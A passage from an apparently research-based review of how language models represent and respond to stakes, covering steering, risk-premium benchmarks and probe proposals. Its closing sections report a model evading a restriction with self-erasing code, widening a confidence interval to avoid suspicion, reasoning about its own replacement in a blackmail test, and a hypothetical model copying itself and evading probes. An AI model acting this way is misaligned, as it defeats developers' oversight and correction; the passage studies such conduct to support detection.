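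Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them rarer. A "perfectionist" direction, which represents a personality trait, had the same effect as "paranoia". Peiris thinks both make the model treat the situation as one that calls for care. This is plausible, and if it's right, a stakes direction might be a better target for steering than fear. But Peiris proposes reversibility only as a candidate, and nobody has yet shown that the model represents it in a way that controls what the model does.

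*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the emotion representations in Claude influence its output without the changes in attention and decision speed that emotions cause in people and animals. Fear may make a nurse slow down and reread a label, but a rise along the "afraid" direction need not have a similar effect on a model.

### Do models become more careful when more is at stake?

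Researchers can also test whether a model's behaviour changes with the stakes without using its activations. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this with money. It measures the risk premium, which is how far below a gamble's expected value a guaranteed payment can fall before the model prefers the gamble. For example, an even chance of $10 million or nothing has an expected value of $5 million, so a model with a 15 per cent premium would accept as little as $4.25 million instead.

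All four frontier models tested become more risk-averse as the stakes rise, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stay close to risk-neutral at every scale. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rises from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rises from 10 to 24 per cent.

The steering results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If models that small hardly respond to stakes in the first place, weak steering effects in them are not good evidence about larger models. The clearest behavioural results come from Claude, but researchers can't train a probe on Claude's activations without access to the model, so most of the stakes probes were trained on other models.

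A model may also have learned to be cautious about money only in familiar problems. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests this with the St. Petersburg game, a well-known puzzle about a gamble with infinite expected value. Most models offer only a modest sum to play, as people do. But when the researchers cap the length of the game or let the model play repeatedly, many models move towards the mathematical limit instead of adjusting as a cautious person would. A model that seems careful in a textbook case may therefore be less careful with a real payment.

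Outside gambling, the effects of higher stakes are mixed. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares matched low- and high-stakes scenarios in which a model has to respect a value such as honesty or confidentiality. In 38 of 144 combinations of model, profession and value, behaviour is more appropriate at high stakes by over 20 percentage points. In 5, it is less appropriate by over 20 points, and the other 101 show no difference that large.

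In the medical scenarios, models appear more willing to disclose information when the situation is more severe, which may explain why the direction of the effect varies. Greater disclosure produces more appropriate responses when the model should tell a patient the truth, but fewer when it should keep a secret. In one of these comparisons, Gemma 3 27B's share of appropriate responses falls from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes. The model therefore responds to the stakes, but not by becoming more careful in general.

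*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models generally become more cautious when the stakes change. Some take part less often and show less initiative, while others hardly change. Taking part less isn't always the careful choice for an assistant that is supposed to help.

It would often be better for a model to ask questions before acting. In Cahyono and Subramanian's test of advice on life decisions, OpenAI's o4-mini asked at least six questions in 51 per cent of its replies, while GPT-4o asked none in 42 per cent. But all the decisions in the test were important, such as whether to have children, so these figures compare models rather than levels of stakes. The models sensibly asked more when a case was less clear-cut, but Cahyono and Subramanian didn't measure whether they would ask less about a trivial decision.

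Models that act through tools show a gap similar to the one in the medical cases. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tests whether agents know about a risk in general, whether they recognise it in a concrete situation, and whether they avoid the risky action. Agents are nearly perfect on the first test, fail the second more often, and fail the third most often. An agent may correctly say that deleting files without a backup is dangerous and then do it. None of these behavioural studies shows that models answer more accurately when a mistake would do more harm, which is what the nurse needs most.

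### Stakes for the model itself

In all of these cases, the consequences mainly affect other people. McKenzie and colleagues also propose probes for situations that are high-stakes for the AI itself. Suppose a model with a goal its developers don't want tries to copy itself to another computer. If the developers notice, they may retrain the model to remove the goal. Getting caught could therefore prevent the model from achieving its goal, and the model might represent those stakes. A probe that detected this representation could warn the developers that the model was about to behave deceptively.

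When McKenzie and colleagues made the proposal in 2025, they thought that models at the time probably lacked the awareness of their own situation that this would require. Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview makes the idea more plausible. In one episode that Peiris discusses, the model got around a restriction with code that then erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Activation features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. This suggests that the model represented the possibility of discovery, but not necessarily any consequences for itself.

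The blackmail experiment is similarly ambiguous. The "desperate" direction is active while the model reads desperate emails from the executive, and again when the model reasons about its own replacement. The second activation could reflect the stakes for the model, or just the urgency of a story in which it plays a character.

To tell stakes for the user apart from stakes for the model, researchers would need texts in which the two vary independently. The nurse's question has high stakes for a patient and none for the model. A routine notice that developers will retrain the model tomorrow might be the reverse. The probe should flag this notice, but if it also flags the same notice about another system or a robot in a novel, it may be detecting only talk of retraining.

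Labeling is a harder problem, because whether retraining matters to a model depends on what it is disposed to pursue, which GPT-4o can't determine from the text. Researchers could train models to pursue known goals, then give them notices about retraining that would either remove the goal or leave it alone. A probe for the model's own stakes should score the notices that threaten the goal higher, and its score for the same notice should change if the model is given a different goal. Removing the probe's direction from the activations should then make the model less likely to hide what it is doing. McKenzie and colleagues expect that a misaligned model might try to subvert such a probe, so the test would also have to include models with a reason to evade it.
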